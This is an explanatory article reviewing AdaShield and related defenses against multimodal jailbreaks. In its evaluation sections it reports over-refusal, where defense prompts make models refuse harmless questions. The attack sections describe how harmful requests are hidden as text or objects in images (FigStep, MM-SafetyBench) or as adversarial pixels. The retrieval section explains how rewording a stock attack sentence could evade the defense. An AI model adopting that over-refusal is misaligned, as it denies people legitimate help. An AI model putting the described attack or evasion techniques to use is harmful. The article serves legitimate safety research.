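# AdaShield: defense prompts against harmful requests hidden in images

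## Harmful requests hidden in images, and the ways to defend against them

AdaShield is a method for protecting AI models that read both images and text from users who put a harmful request in the picture instead of the written question. It adds a written safety instruction, called a defense prompt, to the user's input before the model answers, without changing the model. Yu Wang, Xiaogeng Liu, Yu Li, Muhao Chen and Chaowei Xiao, who worked at Peking University, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the International Digital Economy Academy and the University of California, Davis, described the method in a March 2024 preprint and published it at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) that year. AdaShield-S, the static version, uses a single hand-written defense prompt for every input. AdaShield-A, the adaptive version, retrieves a prompt from a pool that a second language model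 has refined, and adds none if the input doesn't resemble any stored attack.

AdaShield protects multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text and answer in text. Developers train many of these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer such a request anyway. In 2023, several research groups showed that an image could serve as a jailbreak, and AdaShield was one of several defenses that followed within about a year.

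### How a language model comes to read pictures

A typical multimodal model has three parts, according to *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023). An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. A connector converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer from the converted picture and the user's text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the general case, in which each input passes through its own encoder to yield a representation Z, a function f combines these representations, and a final stage g produces the answer Y = g(f(Z₁, …, Zₙ)).

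Developers usually start with an existing language model that has already had safety training on text. The developers of LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, then trained the connector and further trained the language model, while those of MiniGPT-4 trained only the connector. Gong and colleagues argued that a model built this way can interpret a picture but does not apply the refusals it learned from text. As evidence, they plotted the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds formed separate clusters when the questions were typed but overlapped when the same questions were shown as pictures. In a third model, CogVLM, they did not separate in either case, so the explanation may not hold for every design.

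In *MLLM-Protector*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) compared images to a "foreign language", since text models with safety training in English also tend to fail in other languages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. With typed questions, harmless answers scored 1.24 on average and harmful ones 1.93. With images, the order reversed, with harmless answers scoring 1.99 and harmful ones 1.60.

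Training on images can also make a model less safe on text. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the unsafe questions from XSTest, a text-only test, to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model inside it. Vicuna answered 9.5% of them and LLaVA answered 26.5%. Harmful material in LLaVA's training data was part of the cause, but retraining without the examples caught by a filter lowered LLaVA's rate only to 22.5%.

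However, the refusals do not disappear completely. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 1,110 malicious typed questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the question did not need. Four of the models gave a harmless response only about a fifth of the time. Without the pictures, nearly every response was harmless.

### Measuring attacks and defenses

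Researchers in this area commonly measure two kinds of error. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of malicious queries that a scorer counts as answered. Over-refusal, which the AdaShield paper calls over-defense, means refusing harmless requests.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 malicious and 100 harmless queries. Without a defense, the model answers 80 of the malicious queries (an ASR of 80%) and refuses 2 of the harmless ones (an over-refusal rate of 2%). With a defense, it answers 10 malicious queries and refuses 15 harmless ones, so its ASR falls to 10% and its over-refusal rate rises to 15%. On this test, the defense blocks 70 more attacks and wrongly refuses 13 more harmless queries. In a service where only one query in a hundred is malicious, the same rates over 10,000 queries would mean 70 more blocked attacks and 1,287 more wrongly refused harmless queries. ASR means little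 without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refused every query would have an ASR of zero.

Researchers also differ in what they count as an answer to a harmful request. Zong and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, whereas Gong and colleagues read 66,000 responses by hand. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

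### Structure-based attacks

A structure-based attack puts the harmful content into the image as readable words or recognizable objects and keeps the text prompt harmless. In FigStep, the simplest example, the attacker renders the request as text in an image and pairs it with a neutral written instruction to complete what the image shows. This takes no technical skill, and the attacker only needs to be able to query the model.

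To test the attack, Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 500 questions, 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. The topics include illegal activity, hate speech, malware and privacy violations, and three concern expert advice. Across six open models, the average ASR rose from 44.8% for typed questions to 82.5% for pictures. For the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, which had the stricter text training, it rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because one harmful response in five tries was enough to count as a success.

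A smaller experiment on 50 questions isolates the effect of the picture. The researchers typed out everything FigStep contains, including the words in the image, and sent it as text. LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM answered 60%, 30% and 0% of these queries. They answered 92%, 90% and 82% when the same words were split between picture and text.

The second standard test set, *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), came out in the same month, November 2023. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had noticed that LLaVA-1.5 mostly refused a harmful question shown with an unrelated photograph but was much more likely to answer when the photograph matched the subject. They built 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography, political lobbying, privacy violation, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government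 decisions. They took the key phrase out of each question and made three pictures of it (a generated image, the phrase in type, and the two stacked together), which gives 5,040 pairs of image and text. The written question then refers to whatever the picture shows. The AdaShield paper uses this set and calls it QR, for "query-relevant".

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 41.0% for text alone, 45.4% with generated images and 71.5% with typed phrases, so legible words raised the rate far more than generated images did. The rate varied widely between scenarios. The model answered 79% to 95% of the legal, financial, health and government questions without an image, and many people would not call a question about investments malicious. But in the illegal-activity scenario, typed phrases raised the rate from 5% to 79%.

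All of these models are now old, but the weakness persists. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 recent multimodal models in *MME-Safety* and still described cross-modal weaknesses as an easy way around safeguards made for one kind of input.

### Perturbation-based attacks, and why cleaning the pixels does not help

The other family of image jailbreaks, perturbation-based attacks, contains no readable message. The attacker optimizes an image's pixels to push the model toward harmful output. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) began one version with a photograph of a panda and limited the change in each pixel value to 16 on a scale of 255. Over 5,000 rounds, they adjusted the pixels to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The finished picture weakened the model's refusals in general, including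 for requests unrelated to those sentences. The harmful request itself stayed in the typed text. Computing the pixel changes requires access to the model's weights, although pictures made for one model also had some effect on others.

One defense against altered pixels is the purifier, a program that tries to remove the alterations and recover the clean image. Wang and colleagues considered purifiers effective, while Qi and colleagues said that defending against such alterations was still an open problem after a decade of work. The dispute hardly matters for FigStep, because even a perfect purifier would return the picture as a person sees it, with the request still visible.

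Gong and colleagues tried a cruder pixel defense by covering their pictures with heavy random noise. The ASR fell from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM, and stayed at 92% on LLaVA. All three models also did slightly worse on 30 ordinary image questions. Software that reads text from images recovered the words in about 89% of cases, but a Llama 2 model acting as a filter flagged only 40% of the recovered text as harmful.

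### Retraining, checking the output, and describing the image in words

If models are vulnerable because they lack safety training, the direct remedy is to supply it. Zong and colleagues did this with VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images and about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs. Each harmless image comes with one acceptable and one harmful instruction, and each harmful image comes with an answer that explains the problem. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on these data plus 5,000 ordinary examples took under an hour on two high-end graphics processors and reduced its ASR on FigStep from 90.4% to zero. Fine-tuning on text-only safety data in the same way left the ASR at 87%. Without the ordinary examples, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered dropped from 91% to 42%.

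Retraining requires the model's weights, suitable data and some care. Pi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on about 60,000 image-text pairs adapted from a text safety set. ASR did not clearly fall, and the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image-and-text ability, dropped from 30.5 to 19.5. The difference from the VLGuard result is most likely due to the data, since VLGuard's images and instructions belong together and its training mix included normal tasks.

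Pi and colleagues concluded that it was better to leave the model unchanged and correct its responses. Their MLLM-Protector adds two language models. A small one, the harm detector, scores each response as harmful or harmless, and a larger one, the detoxifier, rewrites those flagged as harmful. The detector doesn't take the image as input, so it works the same way however the request was delivered. The defender doesn't need access to the protected model's weights, but does need labeled examples of good and bad answers, a few hours of training, and the hardware to run both models. Every response requires an extra pass through the detector, and every flagged response requires a full rewrite.

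ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On", requires no training. Gou and colleagues built it on their finding that models resume refusing harmful requests when the image is removed. The model first answers as usual, then checks whether its answer is harmful, which LLaVA-1.5-7B judged correctly more than 95% of the time. If it classifies the answer as harmful, it describes the image with the user's question in view, then answers again using the description instead of the image. A query takes two calls to the model, or four if the first answer is flagged. On eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios, ECSO raised the share of harmless responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B to the stacked pictures by 37.6 percentage points, to 86.4%. The researchers left out the other five scenarios because the language models did poorly on them even without images, which suggests that ECSO can restore only the refusals a model learned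 from text training.

The remaining option is to add a defense prompt, which requires no change to the model's weights and no second model. A fixed prompt also needs no training examples or extra model calls, and only makes the input somewhat longer.

That matters most to people who do not own the model. A company that builds a product on another firm's model through a web service can only change the input and inspect the output. It cannot fine-tune the model on VLGuard unless the provider offers that. It could in principle put MLLM-Protector or ECSO around the service, but MLLM-Protector would mean running two more models, and ECSO would mean paying for up to four calls instead of one. Wang and colleagues gave this situation as a main reason for working with prompts. The drawback is that a prompt helps only as far as the model follows it.

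### Defense prompts before AdaShield

The idea of a defense prompt came from work on text-only chatbots. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed a short reminder to behave responsibly before the user's query and another after it. They tested this on 580 attacks, made by combining 58 jailbreak texts with 10 malicious instructions. The ASR fell from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT and from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4, but only from 86.7% to 69.6% on Vicuna, which had little safety training. The researchers argued that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the behavior it is reminded of. If so, reminders may also be less effective on multimodal models such as LLaVA, many of which use a version of Vicuna as their language model. The researchers also proposed having a language model write and improve the reminders automatically,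 as AdaShield-A later did for images. Self-reminders are still a common baseline, and *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares a new jailbreak detector against them.

Gong and colleagues applied the approach to images but judged their defense a failure. They added a prompt to the model's system prompt, telling it to check first for text in the image and not to help if that text was harmful. On their 50-question set, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but left it at 92% on LLaVA.

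Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They put a single sentence directly before the question, asking the model to refuse anything unsafe and explain why. On a 168-question version of MM-SafetyBench, this reduced the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77.3% to 15.7%. Other models improved less, which the researchers attributed to those models' weaker ability to follow instructions.

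Two short prompts were tried on closely related LLaVA models within weeks of each other. One had no effect, and the other produced a drop of more than 60 points. The tests also differed in their attacks, scoring and prompt position, and no one had separated the effects of these factors. Neither group had measured whether its prompt caused over-refusal. Wang and colleagues took FigStep's prompt as a baseline and worked on the wording, adding, among other things, a set phrase for refusals and an instruction for harmless inputs.

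## Writing one fixed defense prompt

The AdaShield-S prompt is five sentences and 66 words long. Wang and colleagues wrote it to follow four design rules, which they call intuitions. A defense prompt should make the model inspect the image, make it check the request step by step, give the exact words of the refusal, and cover safe requests as well as harmful ones. They then tested each rule by removing or rewriting part of the prompt.

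### The prompt, clause by clause

The prompt begins by telling the model to examine the image, before doing anything else, for text or items that "might suggest" harmful, illegal or dangerous activity. If the model finds any, it should not engage with the content. Wang and colleagues considered this first rule the basis of any defense. The FigStep prompt covered only text in the image. Including items in the check extends it to generated pictures like those in MM-SafetyBench.

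The model then has to analyze the image and the written instruction "holistically". Wang and colleagues took the second rule, having two checks in a row, from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers. The resemblance is loose because the prompt does not require the model to write down its steps. On 50 harmful queries, LLaVA took 9.40 seconds per query without a defense and 2.02 seconds with AdaShield-S, which suggests that it gave a short apology rather than a written analysis. On 50 harmless queries, the time per query rose from 1.76 to 2.78 seconds.

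Under the third rule, the model should answer "I am sorry" if the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous. Wang and colleagues argued that models stop helping only when the prompt explicitly states the response.

The last sentence applies the fourth rule, which is meant to limit over-refusal. It begins with "Instead" and tells the model to carry out the user's request "safely and correctly". The wording is clumsy because it doesn't say that the request must first pass both checks, so the model has to infer this.

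The prompt's position is also unclear. Wang and colleagues say it comes before the user's question, and the main version ends by referring to "the following instructions". However, that version begins with "But", and the variants in their experiments refer to "the above instruction", so the prompt probably came after the question in at least some runs.

### Testing the wording

Wang and colleagues compared five other prompts with the full one on CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5-13B. They used 1,448 questions from MM-SafetyBench and 430 from FigStep, and kept the remaining questions for building AdaShield-A. A response counted as a successful attack if it contained none of 42 strings typical of refusals, which *Appendix For AdaShield* lists in full. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

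| Defense prompt | CogVLM, MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA, MM-SafetyBench | CogVLM, FigStep | LLaVA, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.62 | 75.75 | 85.19 | 70.47 |
| Full AdaShield-S prompt | 16.07 | 24.43 | 0.00 | 26.05 |
| Full prompt without "I am sorry" | 74.67 | 64.61 | 80.77 | 62.09 |
| Image check only | 41.58 | 23.56 | 24.42 | 0.23 |
| Combined check of image and instruction only | 39.41 | 24.56 | 0.23 | 11.63 |
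| Short prompt to check the image | 46.83 | 39.28 | 11.63 | 41.85 |
| Short prompt to check the instruction | 51.99 | 39.55 | 15.98 | 53.57 |

The set refusal appears to matter most. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a request to refrain from engaging, the prompt lost nearly all its effect, and the rates were only 4 to 11 points below those with no defense.

This comparison is confounded, though, because a model that follows the full prompt says "I am sorry", which is one of the 42 strings the scorer searches for. A model that follows the altered prompt might decline in other words, or only describe the picture, and the scorer could still count the attack as successful. The bias does not entirely favor the full prompt, since "refrain" is also on the list.

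Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) showed in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* how much the phrase alone can change such a score. They told three models to answer each question and then add "I'm sorry". The attack success rate on FigStep fell to nearly zero. The same instruction made InternVL2, the best of the three at following instructions, appear to refuse all the harmless questions in MM-Vet, although its answers were almost as accurate as before.

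The full AdaShield-S prompt also lowers a second score, Recheck, for which a GPT model checks whether the response violates the safety rules for the topic. For CogVLM on MM-SafetyBench, Recheck fell from 71.80% without a defense to 9.11% with AdaShield-S. Wang and colleagues give no Recheck scores for the altered prompts, so the share of this improvement that comes from the set refusal is unknown.

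*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) later tested a defense that sorts each query by topic, then adds rules for that topic and an explicit action, such as blocking the request. It counted a jailbreak only if the model produced harmful content, so an apology alone was not enough to change the score. On LLaVA-1.5, the jailbreak rate was 71% with topic rules alone and 56% with the action added. General rules with no action did about as well, at 54%. On Llama 3.2 Vision, the rate was 12% with topic rules, with or without the action. These results suggest that stating a response can help, but the effect was far smaller than in Wang and colleagues' table.

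A fixed apology also gives the user no explanation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, describe AdaShield's refusals as rigid.

The evidence that telling the model to inspect the image helps is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They compared two short prompts that were identical except that one told the model to check "the instruction" and the other "the image". The image version did better in all four tests, but the gap was only 0.27 points on LLaVA with MM-SafetyBench. The largest gap was 11.72 points, on LLaVA with FigStep. Even the instruction version reduced CogVLM's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench by more than 30 points.

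Whether using both checks helps depends on the model. Averaged over the four tests, the attack success rate was about 17% for the full prompt, 19% for the combined check alone and 22% for the image check alone. Nearly all of the full prompt's advantage came from CogVLM. When LLaVA was tested with FigStep, the image check alone let through 1 of 430 attacks, while the full prompt let through 112.

Besides the number of checks, the two prompts differ in how they handle a suspicious image. The image-only prompt tells the model to reply "I am sorry" right away, while the full prompt tells it not to engage and includes the apology only after the second check. LLaVA may have handled the more direct instruction better, or the scorer may have favored it. It is also unclear whether the image-only prompt is the better choice for LLaVA, because Wang and colleagues did not test it as a fixed prompt on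 harmless questions.

They did run that test for the closing sentence, using safe requests from MM-Vet. Without the sentence, CogVLM scored 14.3 instead of 45.9, and LLaVA scored 29.8 instead of 35.2. This is the clearest of the four results because it does not depend on the refusal strings. They did not report the attack success rate without the sentence.

### How the full prompt performed

Wang and colleagues compared AdaShield-S with MLLM-Protector and the FigStep prompt on three target models. The FigStep prompt does not give the model a fixed refusal to use. All figures except the MM-Vet scores are percentages of malicious queries.

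| Target model | Defense | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | MM-SafetyBench, Recheck | FigStep, ASR | FigStep, Recheck | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 75.75 | 67.71 | 70.47 | 87.21 | 36.8 |
| | FigStep prompt | 69.50 | 59.38 | 64.88 | 80.93 | 33.1 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 77.96 | 64.69 | 73.72 | 76.51 | 36.3 |
| | AdaShield-S | 24.43 | 20.61 | 26.05 | 35.58 | 35.2 |
| CogVLM-chat-v1.1 | None | 83.62 | 71.80 | 85.19 | 62.74 | 50.0 |
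| | FigStep prompt | 38.05 | 25.75 | 19.54 | 16.05 | 27.4 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 79.97 | 59.68 | 87.67 | 54.42 | 44.0 |
| | AdaShield-S | 16.07 | 9.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | None | 65.75 | 23.92 | 95.71 | 3.33 | 14.8 |
| | FigStep prompt | 5.08 | 17.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.9 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 66.01 | 21.67 | 76.88 | 3.49 | 10.4 |
| | AdaShield-S | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.4 |

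On LLaVA and CogVLM, AdaShield-S was much stronger than the other two defenses by both scores. It stopped every FigStep attack on CogVLM and lowered that model's MM-Vet score by about 4 points. LLaVA's MM-Vet score fell by less than 2 points, but the GPT judge still classified more than a third of its FigStep responses as breaking the rules.

The FigStep prompt did little for LLaVA, as Gong and colleagues had already found. It helped CogVLM far more here than in their own test, where it lowered the rate on 50 questions only from 64% to 48%, as judged by a language model. The two tests used different scoring, so the results do not necessarily conflict. The drop in CogVLM's MM-Vet score from 50.0 to 27.4 also suggests that part of the improvement came from refusing harmless questions.

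MLLM-Protector had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its detector, which missed most harmful responses and had an accuracy of 4.34% on LLaVA's answers in the pornography scenario. The keyword score may also understate the effect of a defense that rewrites answers, because a harmless rewrite need not contain an apology. Improvements on CogVLM were somewhat larger under Recheck, but still small.

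### The collapse of MiniGPT-v2

As measured by attack success rate, AdaShield-S worked best on MiniGPT-v2, whose responses to 1,878 malicious queries all contained a refusal string. But the model's score on MM-Vet, which tests ordinary questions, fell by about 90%, from 14.8 to 1.4. It most likely refused nearly all of those questions too. Garbled answers would also lower the score, and Wang and colleagues did not publish a count of refusals, but they also attributed AdaShield-S's losses on harmless questions to over-refusal.

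The benefit was also smaller than the attack success rate suggests. Without a defense, MiniGPT-v2 had an attack success rate of 95.71% on FigStep, but the GPT judge found violations in only 3.33% of its responses, or about 14 out of 430. The model rarely gave harmful answers even though it rarely refused, perhaps because it was the weakest of the three. On this test, AdaShield-S prevented about 14 harmful responses and made the model nearly useless for everything else. On MM-SafetyBench, the judge found violations in 23.92% of responses without a defense, so there was more harm to prevent.

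Wang and colleagues nevertheless presented both versions of AdaShield as improving robustness without sacrificing general ability. For AdaShield-S, that is roughly true of LLaVA, less true of CogVLM, and false of MiniGPT-v2. The FigStep prompt damaged MiniGPT-v2's general ability just as much, leaving it with a score of 0.9, so the problem is not specific to AdaShield's wording. A model that follows instructions poorly may follow the command to apologize but miss the condition attached to it.

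Stronger models still refuse harmless requests when given AdaShield's prompt. When Guo and colleagues added AdaShield-S to plain requests to describe harmless photographs, several models showed a strong tendency to refuse. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals of harmless prompts rose by more than 80% under AdaShield and another defense on several newer models, including Gemma 3 12B and the much larger Qwen3-VL 235B. Other safety prompts can have the same effect. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one led Qwen3-VL to refuse 43.7% of the harmless questions in one set.

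### Legal, financial and health questions

Besides over-refusal, there was another reason to go beyond a fixed prompt. Wang and colleagues found that AdaShield-S still performed poorly on legal, economic and health questions. Many models have little training to refuse such questions. In Gong and colleagues' tests, the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 answered 67.33% of typed questions on the three expert-advice topics, compared with 5.14% on the other seven.

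The wording of AdaShield-S does not help much here. It tells the model to look for unethical, illegal or dangerous content, but a question about investments is usually none of these, and the prompt does not mention the usage policies that restrict investment advice. This affects the averages considerably because Wang and colleagues class six of the 13 MM-SafetyBench scenarios as hard, including political lobbying, privacy violation and government decisions, and those six contain 48% of the test questions.

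Wang and colleagues blamed the weak results on using one general guideline for every topic, and argued that a defense prompt should contain the specific rules for the kind of question being asked. Ren and colleagues' later results only partly support this, since topic-specific rules worked better than general ones on Llama 3.2 Vision but worse on LLaVA-1.5. Wang and colleagues also wanted to avoid writing a prompt by hand for each topic, so they had a second language model write the prompts.

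## Building a pool of prompts and choosing one for each input

Before deployment, AdaShield-A builds a pool of prompts. For each of a small set of known attacks, a language model called the defender rewrites the fixed prompt until it stops the attack, and the successful version goes into the pool. In use, AdaShield-A compares each incoming query with those attacks to decide which prompt to add, if any.

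### Refining a prompt against known attacks

Wang and colleagues split FigStep into 50 queries for building the pool, 20 for validation and 430 for testing. For MM-SafetyBench, the numbers were 156, 76 and 1,448. Each part covers every topic, but the sets used to build the pool are small, with five queries per topic for FigStep and only four on malware for MM-SafetyBench.

Each query in the building set goes through up to five steps:

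1. The target model answers the query with the current defense prompt, which at the start is the AdaShield-S prompt. If it refuses, the prompt goes straight to step 5.
2. If it does not refuse, the defender receives the failed prompt and the answer, then writes a new prompt and gives its reason for the change.
3. The target model answers again with the new prompt, and a program searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry".
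4. If the program finds none, the defender receives the new failure as well and tries again.
5. A prompt that works is tested on the validation queries. GPT-4 rephrases the prompts that pass, and the rephrased versions that also pass join the pool.

The pool stores each prompt together with the malicious query it was refined for.

The defender is Vicuna-v1.5-13B, an open language model that takes only text, so it never receives the image. It works from the target model's answer, the name of the topic and written safety rules for that topic. Someone therefore has to label the attacks and write the rules before the automatic part can begin. Wang and colleagues also gave the defender a general strategy that closely follows AdaShield-S, in which the target model is told to check the image, compare the whole request with the rules, and say "I am sorry" if the request breaks them.

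One example in AdaShield concerns sexual content. The defender's first prompt told the target model to consider whether the instruction was illegal, unethical or harmful, but the model still explained how to find adult products. The defender then revised the prompt, giving the reason that it needed more specific guidelines and a clear way to respond. The new prompt named the topic, directed the model to the image and included the set apology, and the model refused.

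Some of the refined prompts don't make sense. One for financial questions tells the model to refuse any suggestion, then ends by asking for general advice on investing safely. Another, for political lobbying, tells the model to carry out the instruction if the content *violates* the guidelines, but LLaVA refused anyway. Several mention "scenario 11-Financial_Advice" or a similar label from the test set, which means nothing to the target model. The program keeps such prompts because it checks only the reply. They also suggest that the repeated demand for an apology may matter more than the rules around it.

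The loop has two weaknesses. First, it optimizes for the same refusal phrases that are used to compute the ASR, so a lower ASR partly reflects this overlap. Second, it uses only malicious queries, so a prompt that made the model refuse everything would pass. The defender is instructed to write prompts that encourage legitimate behavior, but no step tests whether they do. The method relies almost entirely on the retrieval stage to protect harmless queries.

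### Choosing a prompt for a new input

AdaShield-A compares queries using CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for text and another for images. CLIP's training gives matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. For each incoming query, AdaShield-A computes a text embedding and an image embedding and joins them end to end into one vector, zₜ. Each stored query has a vector zᵢ made the same way. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

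cos(zₜ, zᵢ) = (zₜ · zᵢ) / (‖zₜ‖ ‖zᵢ‖)

AdaShield-A finds the stored query most similar to the input and adds that query's prompt if the similarity is above a threshold, β, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.7. Otherwise, it treats the input as harmless and adds nothing.

They also normalize the embeddings. If this means scaling the text and image halves to length 1 before joining them, each joined vector has length √2. The product of two such lengths is 2, and the dot product is the sum of the text similarity and the image similarity, so the score is simply their mean:

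cos(zₜ, zᵢ) = (text similarity + image similarity) / 2

The table applies this to four made-up queries, each compared with its closest match in the pool.

| Incoming query | Text similarity | Image similarity | Score | Prompt added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack wording with a new harmful picture | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Ordinary question about a photograph | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Known attack wording with a picture about baking bread | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
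| Harmful request in an unfamiliar format | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |

AdaShield-A handles the first two as intended. The values for the ordinary question are plausible. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found an average similarity of 0.47 between CLIP embeddings of different photographs and 0.51 between those of their captions. However, the closest of many stored queries would usually score somewhat above the average.

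The bread query gets a defense prompt because it resembles an attack. Other harmless queries could easily get one too, since both attack sets rely on stock sentences, such as FigStep's instruction to fill in a numbered list. A query that repeats a stored sentence exactly has a text similarity of 1.0, so its image similarity only has to exceed 0.4, which is less than the average for two unrelated photographs. Nearly any picture sent with that sentence would get a prompt, and the target model would have to recognize harmless requests itself.

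Models often fail to do so. In *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to turn MM-SafetyBench questions into harmless ones with small changes, such as replacing tax evasion with legal tax planning, and made matching images. Without a defense, LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered at least 99% of the harmless versions in each of six topics. With AdaShield, it answered between 11% and 29%. Zhang and colleagues describe AdaShield as a static prompt, so they probably tested AdaShield-S. The results indicate how a model responds to harmless requests once a prompt is attached, but not how often AdaShield-A would attach one.

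The last query in the table shows the opposite error. The request is harmful, but it differs too much from the stored attacks, so the model gets no defense prompt. AdaShield-S would have added its general prompt. An attacker could try to cause this error by rewording the stock sentence. With an image similarity of 0.7, any text similarity of 0.7 or less would avoid the prompt.

### The two thresholds

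Raising β means adding defense prompts to fewer queries, which reduces over-refusal but lets more attacks through. When Wang and colleagues varied β with LLaVA-1.5-13B as the target model, ASR on MM-SafetyBench and the score on MM-Vet, which tests ordinary ability, both rose with it. They used the same two benchmarks for their main results, so 0.7 may suit these benchmarks better than other queries.

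According to the paper, a refined prompt enters the pool only if its ASR on the validation queries is below a second threshold, α, which is set to 0.8. This requirement is very lenient. LLaVA's ASR on the MM-SafetyBench test questions is 75.75% with no defense, so a prompt that had no effect could well pass.

The reported effect of α is also puzzling. Under the stated rule, raising α lets weaker prompts into the pool, which should weaken the defense if it has any effect. Wang and colleagues report that ASR fell instead, and say that a higher α gives a more general pool. Perhaps α is the minimum share of validation attacks that a prompt must block. An α of 0.8 would then mean an ASR of at most 20%, and raising α would make the test stricter. Or a looser test may help by leaving more prompts to choose from. Wang and colleagues do not explain the result, so anyone reproducing the method should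 check the rule in their released code.

### Results on the original tests

The table gives AdaShield-A's results on the three target models, using the same measures as for AdaShield-S. Recheck is the GPT judge's score.

| Target model | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | MM-SafetyBench, Recheck | FigStep, ASR | FigStep, Recheck | MM-Vet score (no defense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 15.22 | 15.43 | 10.47 | 22.33 | 36.3 (36.8) |
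| CogVLM-chat-v1.1 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 51.0 (50.0) |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.9 (14.8) |

Wang and colleagues found that AdaShield-A matched or beat AdaShield-S on every measure in the table. CogVLM improved most clearly, with almost no successful attacks and no loss on MM-Vet. LLaVA remained the weakest. The GPT judge marked about 96 of LLaVA's 430 FigStep responses as breaking the rules, but only about 45 responses lacked a refusal phrase. So at least about 51 responses contained a refusal phrase and were still marked as harmful.

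The best evidence for the similarity threshold comes from MiniGPT-v2. AdaShield-S already stopped every test attack on this model but cut its MM-Vet score to 1.4. With so few failures to correct, the defender probably made few revisions, and the pool would have consisted mostly of the fixed prompt and GPT-4's rephrasings of it. If so, the score's recovery to 13.9 came from withholding the prompt from ordinary questions.

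MM-Vet is an easy test of that ability, however, because its questions are ordinary ones about images and look little like the stored attacks. A good score shows that AdaShield-A can tell everyday questions from queries in an attack format, but not that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones in that format.

### What each part adds

To separate the effect of the refined prompts from that of retrieval, Wang and colleagues added a random prompt from the pool. They also swapped the pools built for LLaVA and CogVLM. The table compares the attack success rates in percent.

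| Defense | LLaVA, MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA, FigStep | CogVLM, MM-SafetyBench | CogVLM, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt (AdaShield-S) | 24.43 | 26.05 | 16.07 | 0.00 |
| Random prompt from the model's own pool | 18.20 | 11.67 | 4.56 | 0.00 |
| Retrieved prompt from the model's own pool | 15.22 | 10.47 | 1.37 | 0.00 |
| Retrieved prompt from the other model's pool | 22.26 | 25.43 | 7.33 | 0.47 |

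Most of the improvement comes from refining the prompts. On LLaVA with MM-SafetyBench, a randomly chosen refined prompt lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 6.2 points compared with the fixed prompt, and retrieval lowered it by another 3.0. On FigStep, retrieval lowered it by only 1.2 points more than random choice. Wang and colleagues call retrieval indispensable, which seems too strong for blocking attacks. It contributes more by determining when to add no prompt.

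The results with random prompts also cast doubt on the reason for building a pool. Wang and colleagues blamed the weakness of AdaShield-S on its lack of topic-specific rules. But a random prompt usually contains rules for the wrong topic, and it still provided most of the benefit. The refined prompts may be better mainly because their instructions to refuse are more forceful.

The choice of starting prompt mattered much less with refinement than when the prompt was fixed. Wang and colleagues started the refinement loop from each of the five alternative prompts they had tested earlier. On LLaVA with MM-SafetyBench, the ASR after refinement ranged from 16.00% to 19.93%. The version without "I am sorry" had an ASR of 64.61% as a fixed prompt but 17.68% after refinement. On FigStep, the range was wider, from 10.47% to 18.61%, and the short prompt to check the instruction led to the highest ASR.

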